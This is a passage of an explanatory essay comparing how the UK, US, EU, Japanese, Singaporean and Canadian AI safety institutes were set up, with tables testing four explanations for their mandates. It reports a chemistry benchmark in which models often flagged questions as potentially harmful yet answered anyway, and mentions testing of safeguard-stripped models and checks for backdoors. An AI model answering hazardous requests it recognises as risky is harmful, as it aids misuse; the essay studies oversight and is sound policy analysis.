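# How national regulatory cultures shaped the mandates of government AI safety institutes

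## The six bodies and what regulatory culture means

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff study or test advanced AI models. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and the EU, Japan, Singapore and Canada set up comparable bodies over the following year. Most of their work concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies and a few nonprofit groups had begun testing such models for dangerous abilities in late 2022 and early 2023, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024). Governments then hired people to do the same work on the public's behalf.

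The six bodies have similar purposes but differ in what they test, whom they employ and what they can require of a company. Each belongs to a state that had been regulating technology for decades. How far those states' older regulatory habits shaped the new bodies is an open question. Answering it requires some agreement on what to compare and what counts as a habit.

### What an institute does

The core activity is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Evaluations typically cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction.

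A recent chemistry test illustrates the steps. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with the US body and released it in October 2026. This account follows FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The US body chose chemistry as the subject. The test measures how much a model helps a novice with chemistry that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and whether the model withholds help when it should. Experts put together 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale kept the questions private because a model that saw them during training could score well without having the underlying ability.

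Scale then ran roughly 30 frontier models on the set. They answered correctly about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. Models often flagged a question as having a possible harmful use but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when they rated the risk high and the benefit low.

These scores measure written answers, and a novice with a good answer may still fail in the lab. Somebody also has to decide how much chemical assistance is too much. Scale's head of policy left that decision to the government, and most institutes leave it to ministers or other agencies.

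### How the six arose

The model came from Britain, where the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. This became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own institute the same month, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Japan followed in February 2024 with a new unit inside an existing agency for information technology. The European Commission, which had been designing AI legislation since 2021, opened its AI Office in early 2024. Singapore gave the role to a digital trust research centre it had funded since 2022. Canada promised money for an institute in April 2024 and opened it that November. The British and Singaporean bodies grew out of older organisations, while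 the American and Japanese ones were new units within long-established agencies.

| Jurisdiction | Founding date | Current name | Host agency | Legal basis at founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, after a transfer announced in July 2026 | Ministerial decision |
| US | November 2023 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Decision of the Department of Commerce |
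| EU | Early 2024 | European AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision; its powers come from the AI Act |
| Japan | February 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Government decision |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Designation by the Infocomm Media Development Authority |
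| Canada | November 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Federal budget commitment |

Only the EU body draws its powers from a statute on AI. Ministers or agencies set up the other five through decisions that needed no vote in parliament, and later ministers could change those decisions just as easily.

The American case is the clearest illustration, because the body has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST (NIST, 2025). By late October 2026 it had become CAISSI, probably because of an executive order issued that September. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump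 directed all departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Older documents keep the older names, so NIST's list of the centre's news contains all three.

Canada's institute also uses the initials CAISI. For more than a year, the US and Canada each had a CAISI, so the initials in a document from that period may refer to either body. The terms "US centre" and "Canadian institute" avoid this confusion. The UK body changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025 but kept the initials AISI, which the Japanese body also uses. The term "UK institute" refers to the UK body under both names.

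### Remit, staffing, testing powers and access

Four features allow a comparison across all six.

Remit is what the government has told the body to work on: which risks, whose models, and for whose benefit. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, its staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They are also to check foreign adversaries' systems for backdoors. Privacy and discrimination, which dominated earlier debates about automated decisions, are not on that list.

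Staffing covers both the number of people and their professions. A body with many machine-learning researchers can invent tests, while one with a few officials will mostly commission tests or adopt other people's. The UK institute has over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister in Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, whereas Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff at its US counterpart in 2024.

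Testing powers are the legal powers staff have to demand documents, test a model without the company's consent, order changes, or impose fines. Access to models is what staff actually get to work with, and it varies in timing and depth. Permission to test a model before its public release is called pre-deployment access, and it leaves time to fix problems first. Depth ranges from the interface that any customer uses to a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

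A government body's access to AI models does not always match its legal powers. In 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested models before release, although neither had the power to require it. A regulator with strong formal powers may still see a model late or see little of it.

An advisory tester reports its findings and leaves others to decide what to do, while a regulator can turn a finding into an order or a penalty. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the UK institute, an advisory tester, said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. That is a serious warning from a government's own experts, but no company has to act on it. Of the six bodies, only the EU's AI Office belongs to a regulator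 of AI models.

The other distinction is between voluntary and compelled access. Access is voluntary if a company can refuse it without legal consequences. A US executive order of June 2026 is voluntary in this sense, even though security agencies run the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how officials use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models the scheme covers, then ask participating developers to hand those models over for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive them. A clause in the order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can require access to a general-purpose model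 and fine a provider that withholds it.

Companies can be under pressure to sign voluntary agreements. Araujo and colleagues suggest that government status probably helped the early institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused risked stricter rules later. An agreement signed partly because of possible legislation lies somewhere between the two categories. It is still voluntary under the legal test, but any account of why the company signed should include the pressure.

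### Regulatory culture as something observable

Regulatory culture means the laws, agencies and habits by which a country handled technological risk before November 2023. "Culture" is a vague word, and the main danger in using it is circular reasoning. If an analyst infers a country's culture from its AI safety institute and then uses that culture to explain the institute, no evidence could prove the explanation wrong.

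The cut-off date and the requirement for written evidence are both protections. Three kinds of evidence qualify. Statutes show which duties and penalties a legislature was willing to impose. Agencies show where a state put its money, powers and specialists. Official papers, such as strategies, white papers and guidelines, show how ministers and civil servants said they would deal with a technology. A habit should appear in more than one of these places and over several years, so a single speech in praise of innovation is not enough.

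Plenty of material meets the standard. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. In March 2023 a British white paper left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new statute.

Some cases are hard to classify. Britain's taskforce of April 2023 predates the cut-off, but it was the UK institute under an earlier name, so counting it as prior culture would make the argument circular again. The EU's AI Act has to be treated as two cases. The Commission's 2021 proposal is fair evidence of how the EU approached AI, but the final rules on general-purpose models, which negotiators agreed only in December 2023, are part of what needs explaining.

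Three traditions are at issue:

- Data protection law gives people rights over information about them and makes organisations justify and document how they use it. An independent authority can investigate and fine those that fall short.
- Industrial policy is the state's effort to build up domestic firms and technologies through subsidies, public research, technical standards and guidance that officials write together with industry. Economy and trade ministries usually lead.
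- The national security tradition treats a technology as something that an enemy or a criminal might use or attack. Defence, intelligence and cyber agencies do the work, with vetted staff, a good deal of secrecy and close ties to a small number of companies.

All six jurisdictions had some of each tradition before 2023. The US, for example, had both a standards laboratory that works with industry and the world's largest signals intelligence agency. Evidence that a tradition shaped a new body therefore has to come from the choices the government made for that body, such as its host, its first staff and the risks on its list, and not just from the tradition's existence.

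### The "first wave" of 2024

Araujo and colleagues made an early attempt to classify these bodies in October 2024. They grouped the UK, US and Japanese bodies as a "first wave" of technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. All were small, and none was responsible for AI policy as a whole. Araujo and colleagues identified three functions centered on evaluation: research, standards, and cooperation with companies and other governments.

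The EU's AI Office differed from the others in this scheme because it regulates a market, although it had a safety unit and planned to run its own evaluations. Singapore and Canada were "potentially similar", but there was too little public information to say more. The paper also covered France and treated its evaluation centre as a possible new trend because France emphasised innovation.

The paper noted a division of labour even within the first wave. The UK and the US were likely to develop new tests, while Japan planned to take up work done elsewhere and had said that its institute would do no research and development. The paper called its account a simplified snapshot and did not address why the institutes had emerged. It remains a useful baseline, partly because it shows that three countries with quite different regulatory histories produced bodies of much the same form within about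 four months, which is hard to explain by national habit.

Several parts of the description are now out of date. Canada's institute has opened, so the lack of information in 2024 no longer justifies leaving it unclassified. The British and American institutes have dropped "safety" from their names, and the US centre's remit now extends beyond safety to tracking international competition in AI and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In 2024 only the UK had published substantial evaluation results, but NIST has since published assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. The US centre leads the government's unclassified evaluations of frontier models, while the order of June 2026 gave the classified cyber assessments to security agencies, with the director of the National Security Agency making the final decision on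 which models they cover.

The paper also credited the institutes' success partly to their distance from ordinary politics. That distance has shrunk in the UK and, reportedly, in the US. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a July fact sheet, announced that the UK institute would move from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, alongside a new AI taskforce serving the prime minister. In the US, two unnamed former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

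The institutes' lack of regulatory powers has lasted better. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre can order a company to change or withhold a model. Britain may be the first to change this. On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would explore stronger protections against AI risks through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Later that month, Smith's critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) described a new clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they are based. If Parliament passes such a clause, ministers could compel access on behalf of the UK institute, though the institute itself would still only advise.

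## Four explanations and what each predicts

If Parliament gives British ministers the power to inspect AI companies, there will be at least four possible explanations. Britain may be extending an older habit of security regulation, or copying the EU. Officials may have found that companies no longer grant enough access by agreement, or a new prime minister may have wanted the power. All four would sound plausible afterwards, so they are useful only if an analyst works out beforehand what each predicts about an institute and what would count against it.

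In *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?* (1988), the legal scholar Robert Kagan described the same difficulty in a much smaller case, how shippers and insurers settle claims for damaged cargo in Rotterdam and New York. The law is virtually the same in both ports, but a Dutch shipping representative told Kagan that claims in New York cost far more in lawyers' bills. Kagan lists three possible explanations. Americans may think differently about legal obligations, which is an argument from tradition. The costs and incentives facing each side may differ, which is close to an argument about bargaining power. Or powerful groups may benefit from the way each port handles claims, which is an argument about politics. Kagan's list doesn't include one port copying the other, but copying is a serious possibility for AI safety institutes.

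### Inherited tradition

On this account, a government responds to a new technology with the laws, agencies and habits it already has. The host agency passes those habits on to the new institute because it supplies the institute's first managers, hiring rules, legal powers and industry contacts.

The political scientist David Vogel did much to establish that such national habits exist. His *National Styles of Regulation* (1986), whose findings Kagan reviews, compared pollution control in Britain and the US. American statutes set detailed nationwide limits and fixed deadlines, with penalties of up to $25,000 a day for excess emissions. Agencies had to publish draft rules and defend their evidence, often in court. British statutes were short and broad. The Alkali Inspectorate, the main air pollution agency, typically set its limits after private talks with company technical staff, and it almost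 never prosecuted. Vogel found no clear evidence that either country's policies had worked better. He attributed the difference in style to Britain's respected civil service, its cooperative businesses and a public that did not much distrust large companies.

The UK institute seems to fit Vogel's account of British regulation, since its experts also deal privately with companies and rely on their cooperation. The US centre fits less well, because the American style he describes should have produced detailed rules and penalties for AI developers, and the centre has neither. Melnick (1986), in *Exceptional Regulation*, pointed out that findings like Vogel's contradicted the usual picture of Americans as attached to free markets and wary of large government.

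*Digital Empires* (2023), by the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, is closer to that usual picture. It contrasts a market-driven American model, which leaves technology companies largely alone, with a rights-driven European one, in which legislators protect individuals through binding law. Bradford's account predicts a voluntary body in the US and a statutory one in the EU, while Vogel's predicts the opposite for the US. Vogel and Bradford studied different industries in different decades, and there is good reason to prefer Bradford's account because digital services are a closer precedent for AI than factory pollution is.

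Countries also differ in which experts they trust. In *Civic Epistemologies*, Sheila Jasanoff uses the title term for how a country's public expects the state to produce, test and use expert knowledge. Her *Judgment Under Siege* (2005) compares Britain, the United States and Germany. British officials rely on individuals with good judgement and a record of public service. Americans put more weight on professional standing and sound scientific method. German committees get their authority from a balanced representation of all the relevant interests. Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) found systematic differences between the same three countries on abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops. Biotechnology is a useful precedent for AI because it too was a new technology with uncertain risks.

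For AI, Jasanoff's work implies that the UK institute would depend on trusted individuals and the US centre on formal methods. Extending the prediction to the EU would mean treating German practice as European, which is doubtful. Early hiring does little to test these ideas. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by a European think tank, reports that the UK body had recruited the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yarin Gal within 81 days. The US body named Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety within 74 days. Both governments wanted well-known researchers, and either of Jasanoff's patterns could explain that. The EU's AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after 104 days. A large administration with formal recruitment rules might be expected to hire slowly, but a shortage of candidates would have had the same effect.

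Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that people learn specialised skills, build relationships and make plans around existing institutions, so switching becomes harder over time. This could help explain how a tradition lasts. In this strict sense, path dependence means that each step in a direction makes another step the same way more likely. Pierson illustrates it with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. After hundreds of draws the proportions hardly change, but nobody could have predicted at the start where they would settle.

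Pierson's argument about path dependence fits host agencies well. A measurement laboratory already has staff, procedures and industry contacts, so asking it to measure AI is cheaper than building a new regulator. But path dependence is much better at explaining why an arrangement lasts than why a country chose it. The institutes themselves are also too young to have built up large switching costs, so the argument applies more to NIST or the European Commission than to the new units inside them.

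The inherited-tradition explanation would be hard to defend if a body's work changed sharply under the same host, or if it stayed the same after the body moved to a very different host. The US centre, which has had three names under one host, allows the first test. The UK institute, whose transfer to the Cabinet Office began only in 2026, allows the second.

### Imitation

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field grow alike. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, illustrates their argument with WNET, a New York public television station that faced large budget cuts in the Reagan years. WNET depended on government money and had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. DiMaggio and Powell call this coercive pressure. Mimetic pressure is the temptation to copy others when nobody is sure what works.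 Normative pressure comes from people with similar professional training, who take their methods with them when they move between employers. Consultants advised WNET to adopt a more top-down structure, and it came to look like any other broadcaster.

Mimetic and normative pressure plausibly affected AI safety institutes too. In late 2023 no government knew how to test a frontier model well, and few people anywhere had the skills. A minister who wanted to act quickly could ask for something like the British body.

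Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for copying between governments. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a symposium on the spread of markets and democracy, define it as earlier choices abroad systematically affecting a government's decisions. They identify four mechanisms: coercion by stronger states, competition for business, learning from results, and emulation. Their null hypothesis, that governments decide independently, deserves attention in the case of AI because every government saw capable chatbots arrive at about the same time and could have reacted similarly without copying. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011), a review of the field, adds that expert communities and international organisations can spread a policy by defining what a responsible state does, as the AI safety summits may have done.

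*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden 2008) distinguishes learning from imitation in a study of smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. A city learns when it considers whether a policy worked elsewhere, and imitates when it copies another city in order to resemble it. Shipan and Volden found that imitation was shorter-lived than the other mechanisms and that smaller cities were more prone to it. Japan founded its institute about three months after the British and American announcements, too soon for anyone to know whether the model worked. If Japan copied, it was therefore imitating more than learning. If states behave like cities, which they may not, the smaller ones should have copied most readily, and the copying should show mainly in documents from the first year or so.

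Resemblance between the institutes proves little by itself, since Gilardi (2016) stresses that diffusion research concerns how policies spread, which is a separate matter from convergence. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, criticises work in DiMaggio and Powell's tradition for concentrating on growing similarity and overlooking divergence. That criticism is relevant to the institutes because they share the task of working on standards, but the legal weight of that work varies widely. Araujo and colleagues note that it ranges from light-touch procedures in Japan and the US to standards that feed into regulation in the EU.

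Good evidence of imitation has to show borrowing. *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, a June 2024 article from the finance think tank OMFIF, called Japan's institute "very similar" to the UK's, but similarity alone doesn't show borrowing. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that NIST's risk management framework influenced Japan's AI guidelines. That is borrowing, but the guidelines are for industry, so it doesn't establish where the institute's mandate came from.

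Imitation cannot explain the British body, which came first, and it explains little about the US body, which the American government announced in the same month. The explanation should be tested on the four later bodies. It would fail for any whose founders cited domestic needs as their reason for departing from the British and American pattern. Contact between officials is not enough to show imitation, since all six governments attended the Bletchley summit.

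### Bargaining power

On the bargaining account, officials write mandates around what companies are likely to accept. Governments need access from developers to test unreleased models, but the leading developers are few and mostly American, and in most countries they can refuse. Iyer notes that institutes need good relationships with AI companies to gain access. Critics therefore worry about regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. If the bargaining account is right, a state with little leverage over developers will choose work that needs no special access, such as guidance or tests of released products.

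A government's leverage can come from the location of companies, the size of its market or the quality of its testers. A government with developers on its own soil can tax, subsidise and legislate for them. A large market gives leverage over foreign companies. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford argues that companies often apply EU rules worldwide because they cannot afford to leave the European market and find it costly to run separate versions of a product. Skilled testers may give smaller states leverage. Some developers told CFG that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it started early. This evidence is anecdotal, and companies have reason to flatter a government tester, but a medium-sized country can offer useful feedback.

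Power can also operate without an open dispute. Pierson describes how a growing imbalance of power can lead the weaker side to give way in advance because it expects to lose. A ministry might never ask for compulsory access if its officials assumed that companies would respond by withdrawing a product or investing elsewhere. The archives would contain no threat or refusal, and an outsider could easily mistake the result for a national preference for voluntary methods.

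An analyst therefore has to measure leverage separately from the outcome, using the location of developers and the size of markets in 2023. If a government with a small market, no leading developer and no special expertise got early and deep access, that would be evidence against the bargaining-power explanation. So would a mandate that ministers had settled before they spoke to any company. Bargaining power probably explains access better than it explains remit, because companies decide which models to hand over but have less influence over a government's list of risks.

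### Political leadership and shocks

Outside the EU, leaders can rewrite an institute's mandate without asking a legislature. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues this about the UK institute, reporting that its mandate shifted twice within 15 months, from broad AI safety to a narrower concern with national security, because of political rather than technical decisions. CFG expected national politics to determine the future of all these institutes, partly through funding. The UK institute started with more than £100 million, while the American one received $10 million for 2024–25 and depended on yearly decisions in Congress. CFG also attributed the UK institute's speed to the support of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister.

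More generally, Pierson argues that elected politicians give little weight to effects that arrive after the next election. This is a reason to expect them to prefer a testing body that opens within months to a statute that takes years.

Shocks are accidents, scandals or sudden advances that force an issue onto the agenda. They seem better at explaining when governments act than how they act. Kagan, following Vogel, notes that the wreck of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* drew British attention to water pollution in the late 1960s, as oil spills off Santa Barbara did in the US. Both countries then passed far-reaching pollution laws but enforced them in very different styles.

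Elections are also an imperfect guide. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the companies that make the most advanced models, and CFG thought this might weaken the UK institute's relationships with them. Labour won that July, but more than two years later the government was still only exploring stronger powers.

The main problem with this explanation is that it can fit almost any change in a remit, since there has nearly always been a new minister and an incident recently. A testable version would have to predict that a remit will change within about a year of a new leader or a serious incident and otherwise stay the same. The evidence would count against it if a remit stayed the same after a change of governing party, or changed greatly when there had been no recent new leader or serious incident.

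### The predictions side by side

The general predictions are as follows.

| Explanation | Remit | Staffing | Powers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited tradition | Risks the host agency already handled | The host's usual professions | Those the country's technology regulators usually have | The country's usual route: private talks, joint standards work or legal demands |
| Imitation | The British and American list of risks | Machine-learning researchers from companies and universities | None | Voluntary agreements on the British and American pattern |
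| Bargaining power | Whatever staff can test with the access they get | More specialists where companies share more | Compulsion where the state has most leverage | Earliest and deepest for states with home developers or large markets |
| Political leadership and shocks | The current leader's priorities | Numbers rise and fall with political support | None until a serious incident | Wider after an incident or a leader's direct appeal to companies |

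The four explanations yield more specific predictions when applied to the six bodies. The entries for tradition summarise what one would expect from each country's laws and policies before November 2023.

| Body | Inherited tradition | Imitation | Bargaining power | Political leadership and shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Experts test security risks by private agreement | No prediction, as a model for others | Good access to Google DeepMind in London, less to American developers | Remit changes with new prime ministers |
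| US centre | Measurement and voluntary standards, with industry | No prediction, as a model for others | Earliest and deepest access of the six | Remit changes after the new president of January 2025 |
| AI Office | Legal duties, documentation and fines | An advisory testing unit | Compulsion, backed by the single market | Priorities shift after the 2024 elections |
| Japanese institute | Guidance for industry, without penalties | British and American methods with few changes | Some early access, and much use of others' results | Remit changes with new prime ministers |
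| Singaporean institute | Practical testing tools for companies | A small version of the UK institute | Tests of released models and products | Little change, since one party has governed throughout |
| Canadian institute | Research through public science bodies | A small version of the UK institute | Tests of released models, with help from allies | Remit changes after the new prime minister of 2025 |

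Some of these predictions are nearly the same. In Singapore, tradition and weak bargaining power both predict work that needs no privileged access. The AI Office is more informative about imitation, because a copy of the UK institute, unlike the AI Office, would have had no power to impose fines. The US centre offers the best chance to separate tradition from politics, because the presidency changed in 2025 while the centre stayed in the same host agency.

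### A worked count: compelled access in 2024

Of these bodies, only the EU's had the legal power at the end of 2024, either itself or through its parent organisation, to make a developer hand over a model for evaluation. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains that power, although the Commission could not use it on general-purpose models until August 2026. An American executive order of October 2023 required some developers to report their test results to the government, but this requirement did not give officials the right to run their own tests.

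The predictions follow from the general table. Tradition, in Bradford's version, predicts that only the EU would compel companies. Canada's government had introduced an AI bill in 2022, but one bill that parliament had not passed does not establish a tradition. Imitation predicts no compulsion anywhere, if we also credit it with predicting the British and American models themselves. Bargaining power predicts compulsion in the US and the EU, where leverage was greatest. The political explanation predicts none, because no AI accident had been serious enough to force ministers to confront the companies.

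| Body | Power to compel access, end of 2024 | Inherited tradition | Imitation | Bargaining power | Political leadership and shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | No | No | No | No | No |
| US centre | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI Office | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Japanese institute | No | No | No | No | No |
| Singaporean institute | No | No | No | No | No |
| Canadian institute | No | No | No | No | No |
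| **Correct predictions** | | **6 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **5 of 6** |

Tradition predicts only one more case correctly than the next-best explanation. Guessing, without any theory, that no government had the power would also have scored five. If exactly one of six bodies has a power, a random pick has about a 17% chance of identifying it. Researchers commonly want the probability of a lucky result to be below 5% before they take a pattern seriously, and six cases with one exception cannot meet that threshold.

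The scores also depend on debatable choices. If Vogel's account of American regulation replaces Bradford's, tradition wrongly predicts compulsion in the US and its score drops to five. Bargaining power rises to six if one argues that a government with developers at home gets access without a law. Imitation falls to three out of four if one leaves out the UK and the US, which had nobody to copy. The political explanation could reach six if the sudden success of chatbots counts as the shock that led European legislators to regulate general-purpose models, but that leaves unexplained why the same shock had no such effect elsewhere.

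The EU is a poor case to rest a conclusion on because several of its features could each explain why it legislated. It has a strong tradition of rights-based law, a very large market and few leading developers of its own. CFG also argues that the AI Office is not really an AI safety institute. It was designed around the AI Act, and the Commission gave it an institute's duties only when governments announced their network of institutes. On that view, the count compares one regulator with five testing bodies. Without the EU, three of the explanations correctly predict all five remaining cases, and the fourth, bargaining power, fails only for the US.

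This evidence only weakly separates the two explanations. Suppose, using invented figures, that tradition made a European power of this kind 90% likely and that bargaining power made it 60% likely. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally probable should then put tradition at 60%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. The separation is similarly weak for any two explanations that both made the result likely.

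### Inference from six cases

Shipan and Volden had 25 years of data on 675 cities to separate their mechanisms. They still concede that the categories are more distinct in theory than in practice, because a neighbouring city that bans smoking in restaurants provides a lesson, changes the competition for customers and sets an example all at once. Six institutes over three years provide far less data. Recording four features of each institute gives 24 observations, which helps, but they are not independent, since a decision to place an institute in a standards laboratory affects its staff, its powers and its relations with companies.

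The countries are not independent of one another. If Canada copied Britain, the features their two institutes share are evidence of one decision and one act of copying, not two separate confirmations of a national tradition. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the nineteenth century about customs that neighbouring societies had borrowed from each other.

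Hindsight is a subtler danger. Every country had several regulatory traditions in 2023, so an analyst who already knows what an institute does can nearly always find a precedent for it. If an explanation based on tradition can fit any mandate, it doesn't predict which one a country will choose.

The explanations also overlap. A prime minister may choose the host agency that then passes on its habits, so that both politics and tradition play a part. Voluntary access in a small country could reflect a habit of cooperation, imitation of the British model or a lack of leverage. The order of events and the reasons officials gave at the time can sometimes show which explanation fits. Habit is the better explanation if ministers had ruled out compulsion for technology companies years before any AI developer objected, while bargaining power is more likely if they dropped a plan for compulsion after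 companies complained.

Written mandates are an imperfect measure of what government bodies do. Kagan's *How Much Do National Styles of Law Matter?* distinguishes the law on the books from the law in action, and in Vogel's own evidence, two very different sets of pollution rules produced roughly comparable results. Two institutes with different legal powers might likewise run much the same tests on much the same models.

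The main protection is that predictions from tradition may rest only on documents older than November 2023. The other three explanations need similar limits. Predictions from imitation should rest on the founding documents of the British and American bodies, those from bargaining power on each state's leverage in 2023, and those from politics on what leaders had said before they made a decision. If a country's older documents support two traditions, both predictions must be kept until the government's choices for the new body show which one fits.

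This rule lets other people check the selection of old documents. A critic who thinks the analysis relies on the wrong British white paper or American statute can propose a better one, provided it has an earlier date. The rule adds no cases, however, and some hindsight remains because whoever selects the documents already knows what happened later.

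## United Kingdom: security testing by agreement with companies

British policy papers from before November 2023 support two different predictions about an AI safety institute. One follows from the science ministry's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing regulators and gave them five principles to apply in their own fields, including safety, fairness and transparency. The medicines regulator, for instance, would deal with AI in medical devices, and the financial regulators with AI in lending. A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme because it exists before any bank or hospital uses it. A government that followed the white paper closely might have set up a small coordinating office and no testing body.

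The other prediction comes from the security agencies. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where vetted staff examined its equipment and code for weaknesses. Huawei paid for the centre under an arrangement with the government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, oversaw the work. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks. Parliament then passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which lets ministers restrict a supplier's equipment in British networks. Britain had therefore already tried expert testing of a foreign company's products by agreement, and had later added legal powers of compulsion. The precedent meets the rule on dates, though it is easier to notice in hindsight.

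Ministers modelled the Frontier AI Taskforce, the UK institute's earlier form, on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. That small team, led by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, reported to the prime minister and ordered vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The AI taskforce also had an investor in charge, Ian Hogarth, and reported directly to the prime minister. The security services were involved before the taskforce became the institute. The taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, listed an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano.

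### The missing data protection regulator

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had hardly any influence on the UK institute, although it had more experience of AI than most British regulators. It had issued guidance on AI and personal data, and in 2022 it fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than £7.5 million.

Much of this is explained by the subject matter, since testing whether a model can break into a computer network need not involve any personal data. The ICO's independence from ministers also made it poorly suited to host a unit that the prime minister wanted to direct and to open within months. The government also did not need a new body to oversee how AI companies use personal data, because the white paper left the ICO in charge of that.

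The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), listed privacy harms and biased outputs among the effects on society that the institute might evaluate. These topics could have given the data protection tradition some influence on the institute's work, but ministers appointed few people who would have pressed for them.

### Remit, money and people

The task of the UK's AI Security Institute is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. According to its website, its funding in 2026 was £66 million a year. It has at least 100 technical staff, priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million to award in research grants.

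The senior staff come from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. In mid-2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI and also advised the prime minister on AI. Between them, the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By late November the directors were Henry de Zoete, who had advised the Sunak government on AI, and Nate Burnikell.

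The UK institute has far more machine-learning researchers and far fewer officials than it would if it had simply inherited the workforce of its host ministry, where the usual professions are policy, law and economics. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's recruits accept lower salaries than companies offer, and they count its success in attracting them as one of its main achievements. Recruits from the companies know how developers train and test models, but they may also be reluctant to offend former colleagues or future employers.

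The July 2026 reorganisation also moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now issues statements from there. At the end of November, the institute's web page announcing *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still placed the institute in the science ministry.

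Lord Vallance leads a separate AI Taskforce that reports to the prime minister. He pressed for the Vaccine Taskforce when he was the government's chief scientific adviser. Britain has now set up a small expert team close to the prime minister three times in six years. This looks like a habit of government, though it has more to do with managing crises than with regulation.

### How the institute tests a model

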